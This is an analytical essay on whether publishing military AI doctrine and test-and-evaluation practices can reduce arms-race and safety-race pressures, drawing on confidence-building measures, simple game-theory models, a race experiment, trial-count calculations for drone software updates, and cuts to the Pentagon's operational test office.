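# Publishing Military AI Doctrine and Safety Practices as a Way to Prevent an Arms Race

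## What militaries publish about AI and the case for publishing it

Some governments publish the rules that their armed forces follow when they develop, test and use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has had a public directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012 and public ethical principles for military AI since 2020, and a number of other states have published defence AI strategies. These documents instruct a government's own officials, but some scholars and UN researchers argue that publishing them also gives rivals less reason to assume the worst and rush their own systems into service, because rivals can read how a military tests its systems and who has to approve them. Militaries that lack such rules can also copy them. Sceptics answer that a government can publish one thing and do another, and that its rivals know this.

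### Military AI, from the recruiting office to the battlefield

Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, and much of it would be familiar in a large company. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, lists recruitment, training, logistics and equipment maintenance among the jobs that militaries increasingly give to AI, alongside surveillance and targeting. A recruiting office might use software to sort applicants, which raises the same concerns about fairness and privacy as it would in civilian hiring. An intelligence unit might use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to summarise reports or label satellite images. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, list both among the defence tasks for such models. At the other extreme from office software, a program proposes targets to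 an officer, who decides whether to strike.

An autonomous weapon system is a narrower category, covering weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that only proposes a target to an officer falls outside the definition, even if the officer relies on it heavily. Governments argue over this distinction. After press reports that Israel's forces were using AI to generate targets in Gaza, Israel replied that it did not use AI to select targets without human involvement. As Marijan notes, it gave little information on how the systems worked, and the reply did not satisfy people alarmed by the reports.

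AI also differs from most of what states have tried to monitor in each other's arsenals. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compares AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine and contrasts it with discrete technologies such as missiles. If a general staff knows that a rival has missiles, it can infer a fair amount about what the rival could do with them, but it learns very little from knowing that the rival has a capable language model. As Shoker and colleagues point out, possession of a general-purpose technology does not predict how its owner means to use it. Written rules provide at least some evidence of how a military uses AI.

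### What governments put on paper

Published guidance means the strategies, directives, principles and manuals on how a military should develop, test and use AI. Writers often call all of it "doctrine", though soldiers tend to use that word only for teaching on how forces fight. Some of it covers safety practices, especially test and evaluation, in which a military checks that a system works as intended before and after fielding it.

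American documents are the usual example. In 2019 the US Department of Defense released an unclassified summary of its AI strategy, with the aim of "leading in military ethics and AI safety". The same year the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, proposed AI principles to the department. The department adopted them in early 2020, and they say its AI systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Horowitz and Scharre write in the CNAS paper that stating such principles is different from building the bureaucratic processes that make people comply with them.

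Most states have published much less. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advises governments on arms questions, reviewed the available national documents for its *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024). Yasmin Afina, who drafted the guidelines, found that most national AI policies left out security and defence or barely touched on them. Only a handful had a section on the subject, and fewer still were devoted entirely to it. Afina advised governments to decide deliberately whether to publish a defence AI strategy, and to consider writing one version for the public and a fuller, classified one for officials. The final *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* came out in October 2026, so governments starting from nothing now have a template.

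Governments also change their written policies. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), a preliminary report commissioned by UNIDIR, compares defence AI policy in the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and India, and describes the American position as having shifted rapidly.

### Arms races, security dilemmas and confidence

An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which each state builds because the other does. One common cause is the security dilemma, in which a step that one state takes to protect itself makes another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind, even if neither wants to attack. Suppose a navy buys patrol drones that continue their mission when they lose radio contact. The neighbouring navy cannot tell whether the drones are meant to guard a coast or to raid one, so it buys its own, and the first navy takes this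 as proof that it was right to worry.

Horowitz and Scharre distinguish an arms race from a race to the bottom on safety, in which each side cuts testing or safeguards because it expects the other to do so. Either can happen without the other, since two states could neglect safety on modest budgets or build up large arsenals of carefully tested weapons. Publishing guidance could mainly help prevent a race to the bottom, because a public rule on testing doesn't remove any weapons from service. It could slow an arms race only to the extent that mistaken fears are driving it.

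Diplomats class this kind of publication as a confidence-building measure, a step such as notification, data exchange or observation that reduces mistrust without limiting weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) quotes the standard UN definition, which begins "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and ends with building mutual trust between countries. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them, all voluntarily. Arms control agreements go further by requiring states to give up certain weapons or certain uses of them.

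In September 2026, before President Xi Jinping visited the White House, American officials proposed a dialogue with China in which the two countries would also notify each other of AI-related security incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. According to the American account of the visit, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue and set up a channel for incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges these measures to be confidence-building rather than arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI work or change the balance between them, and they include no means of enforcement or verification.

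It is less clear whether a government can build confidence alone. Horowitz and Scharre count unilateral acts as confidence-building measures. Puscas also accepts that one state can promote such measures by itself, but adds that the procedures produce trust only if states develop and apply them jointly. A strategy that one defence ministry writes and publishes on its own does not meet that condition. Puscas calls the national defence AI strategies of recent years "incipient" confidence-building measures, which seems about right, since they can reassure other states but were written without them.

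The last term, norm, means a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is law. When Indian and Chinese troops fought along their Himalayan border in 2020, they generally did not use firearms, in line with earlier agreements. Horowitz and Scharre think this restraint probably kept the death toll down. A rule published by one country becomes a norm only when other states start to expect the same conduct of themselves and each other.

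### Three meanings of transparency

People who call for "transparency" in military AI can want quite different things, and they do not always notice that they disagree.

Transparency about military AI can mean three things. The first is openness between states, which Marijan calls external transparency. It covers what a government lets other governments know about its military's policies and systems. The second is openness to a government's own legislature and public. Afina's draft guidelines for UNIDIR list these two as separate benefits of a national strategy. Citizens learn what the armed forces intend and can oversee it, while foreign governments gain clarity, which serves as a confidence-building measure. The third meaning is technical and concerns whether the people who operate a system can understand what it is doing and why. Engineers speak of explainability, and Marijan uses the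 term internal transparency for what a military's own personnel can know about a system. Such understanding is difficult with deep neural networks because even their designers often cannot trace an output to a reason.

In the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, states say that they should develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that are transparent to their own "relevant defense personnel". A government could fully keep that promise without disclosing anything to its rivals.

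The argument about arms races concerns openness between states, but openness at home supports it. A foreign reader has more reason to take a rule seriously if a parliament or a newspaper can catch the government breaking it, and ministry officials who want more testing can cite the public text. This support is uneven because democracies tend to disclose more than authoritarian states and, as Marijan adds, even democracies vary in how reliable their disclosures are. Explainability is relevant only indirectly, when a military tells others how it makes sure that its operators understand their systems. In 2015, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) proposed a roughly similar exchange at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, in which states would have told each other about their procedures for deploying weapons and the kind of human control each system allows.

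### The argument in five premises

Few of its advocates set the argument out in full. Put together from their work, it goes like this:

1. Competition leads militaries to field AI before it is safe, partly because each misjudges the other. A military that believes its rival is about to deploy a system shortens its own trials, and the rival, seeing this or guessing it, does the same.

2. The speed of software makes this worse. A military can change what a weapon does by changing its code, which outsiders cannot see, and its own rules and trials may not keep up. That battlefield technology outpaces militaries is by now a "now-familiar point" to Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*.

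3. Publishing rules and safety practices gives other militaries a standard to copy. If enough of them copy it, the standard may harden into a norm.

4. Rivals believe what a government publishes, and the commitment lasts. A rule that its readers take for propaganda reassures nobody, and neither does one that they expect the next administration to drop.

5. Disclosure costs less in security and military advantage than it gains. The government can leave out whatever would help an enemy defeat its systems and still publish enough to be worth reading.

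If all five hold, a government that publishes its rules makes a race to the bottom less likely and gives up little.

Copying and reassurance are separate ways to reach the same goal, and only reassurance depends on trust. A military might adopt a rival's published test procedure because the procedure is good, while believing nothing else the rival says. So premise 3 could still partly support the case if premise 4 were false. Premise 1 has a weak point in the words "partly because each misjudges the other". If a military cuts its trials short because it has correctly judged that its rival is rushing, better information will not slow either of them down. Premise 5 can also count against premise 3, because militaries that successfully copy a standard end up with weapons that work better.

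### Advocates and doubters

In the United States, Horowitz has made the case longest. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) argued that dialogue and information-sharing on the Cold War model could help states learn faster how military AI affects warfare, and so reduce the danger that comes from each state's uncertainty. His January 2021 paper with Scharre applied the idea to published principles and to test and evaluation. In Geneva, UNIDIR has taken up the idea in Puscas's study, Afina's guidelines and, most recently, *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), which covers what military AI talks can learn from those on cyber security.

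Others propose the same remedy for different reasons. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, would adapt the European system of military information exchange to reduce the danger of misperception and unintended escalation. A report on SIPRI's website (2025) presents confidence-building measures as a way out of deadlock in talks on governing military AI. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues for such measures between the United States and China on the ground that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone is governing it.

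Advocates of publication raise many of the doubts about it. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney thought that confidence-building measures modeled on those of the Cold War would probably fail unless states adapted them to present conditions. Horowitz and Scharre warned that principles plainly at odds with a state's conduct "ring hollow" and can discredit the norm along with the state. They also noted that openness about testing, if it succeeds, may help an adversary field more effective systems. Puscas writes that national strategies do not in themselves build trust among adversaries, and reports that a number of states at the Geneva talks insist that confidence-building must not replace a treaty. Shoker and colleagues write that non-binding measures are easy to adopt because they lack legal force, but that a government can revoke them for the same reason, in protest at a competitor's actions. Marijan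 expects many military uses of AI to stay secret whatever governments promise, because states fear giving away a technical edge or showing an enemy how to tamper with a system's data.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre considered talk of an "AI arms race" overblown because military spending on AI was still relatively modest, and they thought armed forces were adopting it much as they had earlier adopted computers and networks. By November 2026 Lonergan was describing fierce competition between the United States and China, "or even an 'arms race'", with AI tools already in use in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Whether or not the competition counted as an arms race, Horowitz and Scharre worried that a military could cut its tests short merely because it feared that others would deploy first.

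## How competition can lead militaries to cut corners on AI safety

Later in 2021, Scharre returned to this worry in his own article, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021). He argued that military AI did not amount to an arms race and that governments should stop calling it one. But he still thought that belief in a race could lead them to skimp on testing and so cause accidents, even if there was no race. Premise 1 needs only this second claim. Whether there is a race still matters, because the harder two states are really competing, the less their haste can be explained by a misunderstanding.

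### Whether the spending amounts to an arms race

Scharre took his test for an arms race from Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined one as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. The states must also be roughly comparable in power and have closely entangled foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on power and policy, but did not think their spending met the condition on growth. Bloomberg Government, a research service, had found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the total.

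China and the United States were still short of Wallace's threshold in 2025. SIPRI (2026) estimates that China's military spending rose by 7.4 per cent after inflation, to $336 billion, the largest annual rise in a decade. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent, to $954 billion. That fall is weak evidence of restraint, since it came mainly from a drop in military aid to other countries, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor. From 2016 to 2025, Chinese spending grew by about 5.5 per cent a year and American spending by little more than 1 per cent. Both countries also keep spending heavily on traditional weapons. In 2025 the United States allocated $23.8 billion to two classes of submarine, and China tested prototypes of two new combat aircraft.

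In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027, 42 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software for coordinating them. The group had received $225.9 million in 2026. Not all of the new money would go to AI. Officials told DefenseScoop (2026) that about $70 billion for drones and defences against them was going into existing systems.

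Congress seems unlikely to provide most of the $55 billion planned for the Pentagon's drone group, DAWG. All but $1 billion was to come through reconciliation, a special procedure outside the annual defence budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). In June, Novelly (2026) reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that the senators who write the annual defence budget doubted there would be another reconciliation bill. Their draft budget, summarised in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, of which an additional $3 billion is for the group. It also includes $14 billion for the F-35 fighter and $42 billion for shipbuilding.

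In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025, Scharre repeated that military AI was "clearly not an arms race". He said that AI took about 1 per cent of the US defence budget and that anyone who looked at the spending would see that the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35. The April request would have put spending on AI above spending on the F-35, and the Senate draft would put the F-35 first again.

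On Wallace's definition, Scharre's first claim still holds for the United States and China, though by a smaller margin than in 2021. American spending on military AI has probably grown fast. Samvada World's *AI as a Geopolitical Weapon* puts the Pentagon's 2026 request for AI and autonomy at $13.4 billion, compared with Bloomberg's figure of $5 billion for 2020. The two figures do not count the same things, but if they are roughly comparable, the growth is close to 18 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. For China, the same article reports more than 500 military purchases involving AI but gives no spending figure to compare with the American one.

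The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the draft bill by citing the threat from four rivals, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The committee calls the total funding the largest in American history when adjusted for inflation, although at 3.22 per cent of national income it is well below the Cold War average.

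Wallace's measure is also incomplete because it tracks total military spending. It would miss a race in which states moved money from old weapons to new ones. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported that the Pentagon would consider doing this if the reconciliation bill failed. A military could rebuild itself around autonomous systems this way while its total budget stayed the same.

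### Why believing in a race is dangerous

Scharre's second claim does not depend on any budget. AI that learns from data can fail in ways that older test methods miss. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, judged deep neural networks immature in reliability and doubted that engineers could verify them by the usual methods. In 2019 the research organisation RAND found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Proper trials therefore take time, and nobody can say exactly how much is enough, so a defence ministry that fears falling behind a rival can easily shorten them.

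Some American officials have encouraged that fear. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, wrote in 2020 that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it". The National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress, thought Russia and China were likely to test their AI less rigorously than the United States would before fielding it. Scharre largely agreed about Russia and China, but he worried that talk of speed could contribute to a rush to deploy AI.

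He later told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese military might take more risks in testing because it feels behind, or because senior leaders order it to deploy a system regardless of its failure rate. But he also said that the serving and former Chinese officers he had spoken to were sceptical of AI and wanted people to supervise it. If those officers are typical, Americans who expect China to be careless are partly mistaken, and published rules might correct them. Whether that would change what either country does depends on how much a state gains by rushing.

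### A game between two states

Suppose two states are developing the same kind of AI weapon. Each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to test it fully or rush it into service. If both test fully, each gets a payoff of 4. If both rush, each gets 2, because they keep pace with each other but own weapons that may fail. If only one rushes, the state that tests gets 0. The payoff to the state that rushes matters most. Suppose at first that it is 3, meaning that a head start with an accident-prone weapon is worth something, but less than both sides testing.

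| One state's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 4 | 0 |
| It rushes | 3 (or 5) | 2 |

Let *p* be one state's estimate of the probability that the other is careful. Being careful then has an expected value of 4*p*, and rushing has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. If *p* is 0.5, the state expects 2 from being careful and 2.5 from rushing, so it rushes, even though both states would do better if both were careful. If *p* rises to 0.7, it expects 2.8 from being careful and 2.7 from rushing, so it tests properly. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt.

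Now suppose the payoff from rushing alone is 5. The average payoff from rushing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Care would have a higher average payoff only if *p* were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability, so the state rushes even when it is certain that its rival is careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would still prefer 4 each to 2 each, but neither will stop rushing if it learns that the other is being careful.

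Information about restraint can therefore help only when rushing alone has a lower payoff than shared care, and only if it raises the rival's estimate, *p*, above the threshold. A published testing rule that raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.5 does not change what the rival does, because 0.5 is still below the threshold. If the payoff from rushing alone is *r*, where *r* is less than 4, the threshold is 2/(6 − *r*). It is 0.8 when *r* is 3.5 and approaches 1 as *r* approaches 4, so the more a head start is worth, the more convincing the reassurance has to be. The game also leaves out how far each side has progressed, and in some models of technology races, news about a rival's progress changes how much risk each side takes.

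The game also models a single decision, whereas states decide repeatedly. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state may stay careful because it expects that rushing would lead its rival to rush too. This restraint requires each side to see what the other actually does, so a published promise may not be enough.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported how people behaved in a repeated race of this sort. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company developing a technology in competition with one rival. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round whatever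 the rival did: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. After five rounds, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending with each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the two split if they were tied.

Each Unsafe choice also raised the risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything a winning or tied player had earned. Players who chose Unsafe in every round ran the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on their group. Choosing Unsafe in half the rounds halved that risk, to 30 per cent for a player in the 60 per cent group.

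Players who never change strategy can expect to gain from choosing Unsafe against a Safe rival, compared with both choosing Safe, only in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each. A player who always chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival expects about 109 units when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 49 when it is 60 per cent and 12 when it is 90 per cent. The 60 and 90 per cent groups faced a stag hunt. Even the 10 per cent group did not face a true prisoner's dilemma, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, slightly more than two who always chose Safe.

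Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often in the 90 per cent group than in the 60 per cent group, but they found no difference. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict who would choose Unsafe either. Participants chose Unsafe often in every group, including the one in which it was most likely to make them lose everything. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and their paper reports its results inconsistently. A figure caption reports less Unsafe play in that group than in the other two, while the regression estimates suggest there was more.

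When both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns, and the clearest was in how players responded to each other. In their fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position in the race had about 80 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the type of model they had registered in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

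The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but that result is barely significant in one version of the model (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

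The experiment's participants, recruited online, are a poor stand-in for defence ministries. They had no testing staff to object and no allies to reassure, and they bore the whole risk of their own accidents, whereas a faulty weapon can also kill people in other countries. The prize was several times what anyone could earn along the way, so winning mattered more than it may in a long military competition. Still, the experiment does show that carelessness can spread between two competitors even when neither likes taking risks. If states behave even somewhat similarly, a government that visibly rushes could lead its rivals to take less care.

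Each player could also see the rival's last choice, accumulated risk and position in the race, which is information no general staff has. Unsafe play was still common. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency between competitors, but they did not vary how much the players could see, so their data cannot show whether openness made the race safer.

### Whether militaries would accept unreliable weapons

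One objection to this argument is that armed forces have their own reasons to want weapons that work. Commanders will not rely on a system they distrust, and a system that misidentifies targets may fire on its own side. In his podcast interview with Rodriguez, Scharre recalled friendly-fire incidents in 2003 involving the Patriot, an American air-defence system with automated modes. He also said that senior American officers generally want people to stay in control because they have a healthy scepticism about AI.

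He concedes much of this in his 2021 article. Militaries often build equipment to survive harsher conditions than commercial products can, even when that makes it heavier or harder to use. The US Navy's submarine force has kept its accident rate extremely low through strict procedures.

This objection changes the payoffs in the two-state game. Suppose rushed weapons fail so often that a careful state still gets 3 when its rival rushes, while the other payoffs stay as they were in the stag hunt. A state then does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival is careful, and 3 rather than 2 if the rival rushes. There would be no race to the bottom, so states would not need to publish anything to prevent one.

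Scharre replies by pointing to the record of American weapons programmes. More than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces, and he describes this as business as usual. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under time pressure, the programme had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused one of the crashes, in which 19 people died. Slow procurement does not guarantee thorough testing either, since the F-35 programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment but put the aircraft into production before its first test flight.

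These cases show that militaries can compromise on reliability, despite their interest in it, when a schedule is tight, but they are weaker evidence about rivalry. The V-22's programme manager blamed the need to meet a funding date, and Scharre does not suggest that foreign competition put pressure on either aircraft programme. One could reasonably expect a rival's progress to tighten schedules too, but Scharre relies on civilian examples for that step, such as self-driving cars, where he says competition may have contributed to accidents.

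Self-interest has other limits. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology in advance, and an organisation that badly wants to deploy it may convince itself that the risk is low, as sociologists have argued NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. A system can also be reliable enough for its owner while endangering others. A self-steering patrol boat, for example, might do its job well for months but occasionally pass too close to a foreign warship, and its own navy would have little reason to withdraw it until there was a collision. Scharre worries about such incidents in the South China Sea and near Taiwan, though he doubts they would start a war unless leaders were already looking for a reason to fight.

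Whether military AI looks more like the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma probably depends on the weapon and on whether there is a war. In peacetime, militaries look to gain little by cutting a trial short. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the US military is at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, so it hardly matters if American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months. By the same reasoning, saving a few months on testing would make little difference, and a serious failure in service could cause a longer delay than the time saved. That is closer to the version in which rushing alone has a payoff of 3.

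War raises the value of a head start. Russia has turned to buying cheap weapons in large numbers, and SIPRI notes that its drones have partly made up for earlier losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. A cheap drone that fails one time in five may still be worth launching. Faster decisions could also make unreliable systems worth using. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the country would respond if a competitor's machines made worse decisions than people but made them faster. If faster machines win battles even when they choose badly, the payoff for rushing alone is 5 and a rival's good testing rules are irrelevant. A published standard could therefore do some good between the United States and China while they are at peace, but would probably do very little between Russia and Ukraine.

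## What changes when weapons are updated at the speed of software

The war in Ukraine also shows that software lets armies improve their weapons faster. The F-35 took decades to develop, but a drone unit can load new guidance software between sorties. Premise 2 is that this speed makes a race to the bottom worse, because a military cannot run trials or revise its rules as fast as it updates its software.

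### From aircraft programmes to software updates

In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimate that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Ukraine fields around 400 types and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. A battlefield management system called Delta links them. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. It then grew one application at a time as wartime needs arose, gaining tools to keep drones out of each other's way, tell friend from foe and analyse live video with AI. Russia is hurriedly building an equivalent called Svod and has in effect shelved a twenty-year-old command project designed from the top down.

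Bondar and Mande argue that the software commanding the drones is itself becoming a weapon. If they are right, a single update to that software could change how hundreds of drones choose targets, without anyone having to touch a drone.

Short cycles also make caution a greater disadvantage. A three-month trial adds 1 per cent to the length of a 25-year aircraft programme. If a drone's guidance software changes every two weeks, a unit that waits three months for a trial falls six versions behind. In the two-state game, that raises a state's payoff from rushing while the other state does not.

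Fast updates can also reduce the risks in two ways. A lead in software may not last, which makes it less valuable, since a jammer that defeats this month's drones may be useless against next month's. Fast updates can also make weapons safer, because engineers may be able to fix in days a fault that would once have grounded a fleet for months. Speed is therefore dangerous when militaries can change a weapon faster than they can find out what the change did, but it does not by itself make them careless.

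### Why testing does not speed up with development

One reason for the gap is that a bad update gives every drone that installs it the same flaw, perhaps on the same day, whereas a bad weld weakens only one hull.

The behaviour of a trained model is also hard to predict. An engineer who edits ordinary code can usually trace which functions depend on the edited lines. Retraining a neural network changes many of its internal values at once, so a model that gets better at spotting camouflaged tanks may get worse at something nobody thought to check. Browne and Bailey point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways. Software that recognises targets well in clear weather, by contrast, may fail in fog. Browne and Bailey also warn that an AI system could reach level 7 on the Pentagon's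 nine-point scale of technological readiness, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

Browne and Bailey note that a system that was ready when it entered service can become "un-ready" later, because its performance drifts or someone retrains it. Freezing the software doesn't prevent this. If the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage, earlier trials no longer reflect the conditions the system faces.

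Military organisations add their own delays. Sean Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, found that the American services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, although the Pentagon wants new commercial AI models in use within 30 days of release. He adds in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney 2026) that each service decides for itself how much test evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would start again and wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's results. A joint standard would remove some of this delay, but it wouldn't reduce the number of trials the first service has to run.

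### How many trials an update needs

Suppose a defence ministry wants 95 per cent confidence that a drone's guidance fails in fewer than 1 per cent of attacks. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.99ⁿ. The ministry needs that chance to be 5 per cent or less, which takes at least 299 trials without a failure.

If the guidance software changes every 14 days and each change voids all earlier evidence, the ministry must run 299 new trials for each version, or about 21 a day, for as long as the drone is in service. At that rate, it finishes testing each version just as the next one arrives. To finish halfway through each cycle, it would need to run about 43 trials a day.

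| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed | Trials a day over 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 1 |
| 10% | 29 | 2 |
| 1% | 299 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 214 |

The 14-day interval is assumed rather than measured, and Ukraine's 400 types surely do not all change at the same rate. With monthly updates, the ministry would need about 10 trials a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, that testers can recognise a failure, and that test conditions match those in the field. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy, for the reasons Browne and Bailey give.

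This calculation can understate the number of trials needed, because it assumes that none of them fails. After one failure, the ministry would need 473 trials in all to reach the same conclusion. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

If each of Ukraine's 400 drone types needed its own evidence on this schedule, testers would have to run more than 8,500 trials a day. The armed forces use about 6,700 drones a day, if "hundreds of thousands" a month means 200,000. No army at war will fly more drones in testing than in combat, though many types probably share software, which would reduce the number of trials needed.

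Ukraine wouldn't have much reason to, either. If a cheap drone is worth launching even when it fails almost one time in five, 14 trials without a failure are enough, or one a day for two weeks. Ruling out a one-in-a-thousand chance that it hits a civilian bus or strays across a neutral border takes about 3,000 trials, or 214 a day over the same period. A military under pressure is therefore most likely to skimp on the tests that matter to bystanders and foreign governments.

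Engineers have several ways to reduce the amount of new testing. In regression testing, they rerun existing tests to check that an update has not broken what used to work. If the update changes only the battery display, they can reasonably keep the old evidence on target recognition. If they can justify keeping two-thirds of the evidence, the ministry needs about 100 new trials per update, or seven a day. Keeping old evidence is harder to justify for a retrained network, because retraining may affect any part of its behaviour.

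Browne and Bailey think that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. No military could afford to fly that many, but a data centre can run them cheaply. The results are only as good as the simulator, and one modelled on last season's battlefield will miss any jamming introduced since.

Staged release means giving an update to a few units first. Twenty reusable drones that each fly twice a day would complete 299 flights in about a week. If the update had raised the failure rate to 5 per cent, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one failure on the first day, while the rest of the force could still keep the old version. But the first units would be testing the software in combat, where it can be hard to tell a software fault from jamming or operator error.

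A military using these methods can probably keep up with frequent changes to ordinary code. The methods help least with retrained models that select targets, and premise 2 is strongest for those models.

### The Pentagon's test office

Somebody independent also has to judge the evidence. In the United States the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation does this, heading an office that Congress set up in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to its staff. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes him as saying that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Former senior defence officials replied that the Pentagon could lose critical independent oversight.

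Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has since measured the effect of the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The test office had 89 authorised civilian posts in its front office and testing divisions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. It oversaw 265 weapons programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO accepts that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

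The gap in oversight is widest where the Pentagon is trying to field weapons fastest. Scanlon reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) that the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 projects on one fast-track route in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them.

In April 2026 the administration proposed a further cut to operational test and evaluation, from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, a reduction of two-thirds. The figures are from *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget table from the Department of War, the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.

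Congress has not yet decided on the proposed cut. In June a subcommittee bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) provided $127.4 million, which is $15 million more than the request but 62 per cent less than in 2026. The full committee approved a defence bill later that month by 34 votes to 27, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* (2026). Its Senate counterpart was still preparing a draft in mid-November. In early December the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on the 11th (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026). Congress could still provide more money. For 2026 it gave the office about $18 million more than the White House had requested and formally expressed concern about the staff cuts, according to a news story on ArcaMax. But the House figure suggests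 that a large cut will survive.

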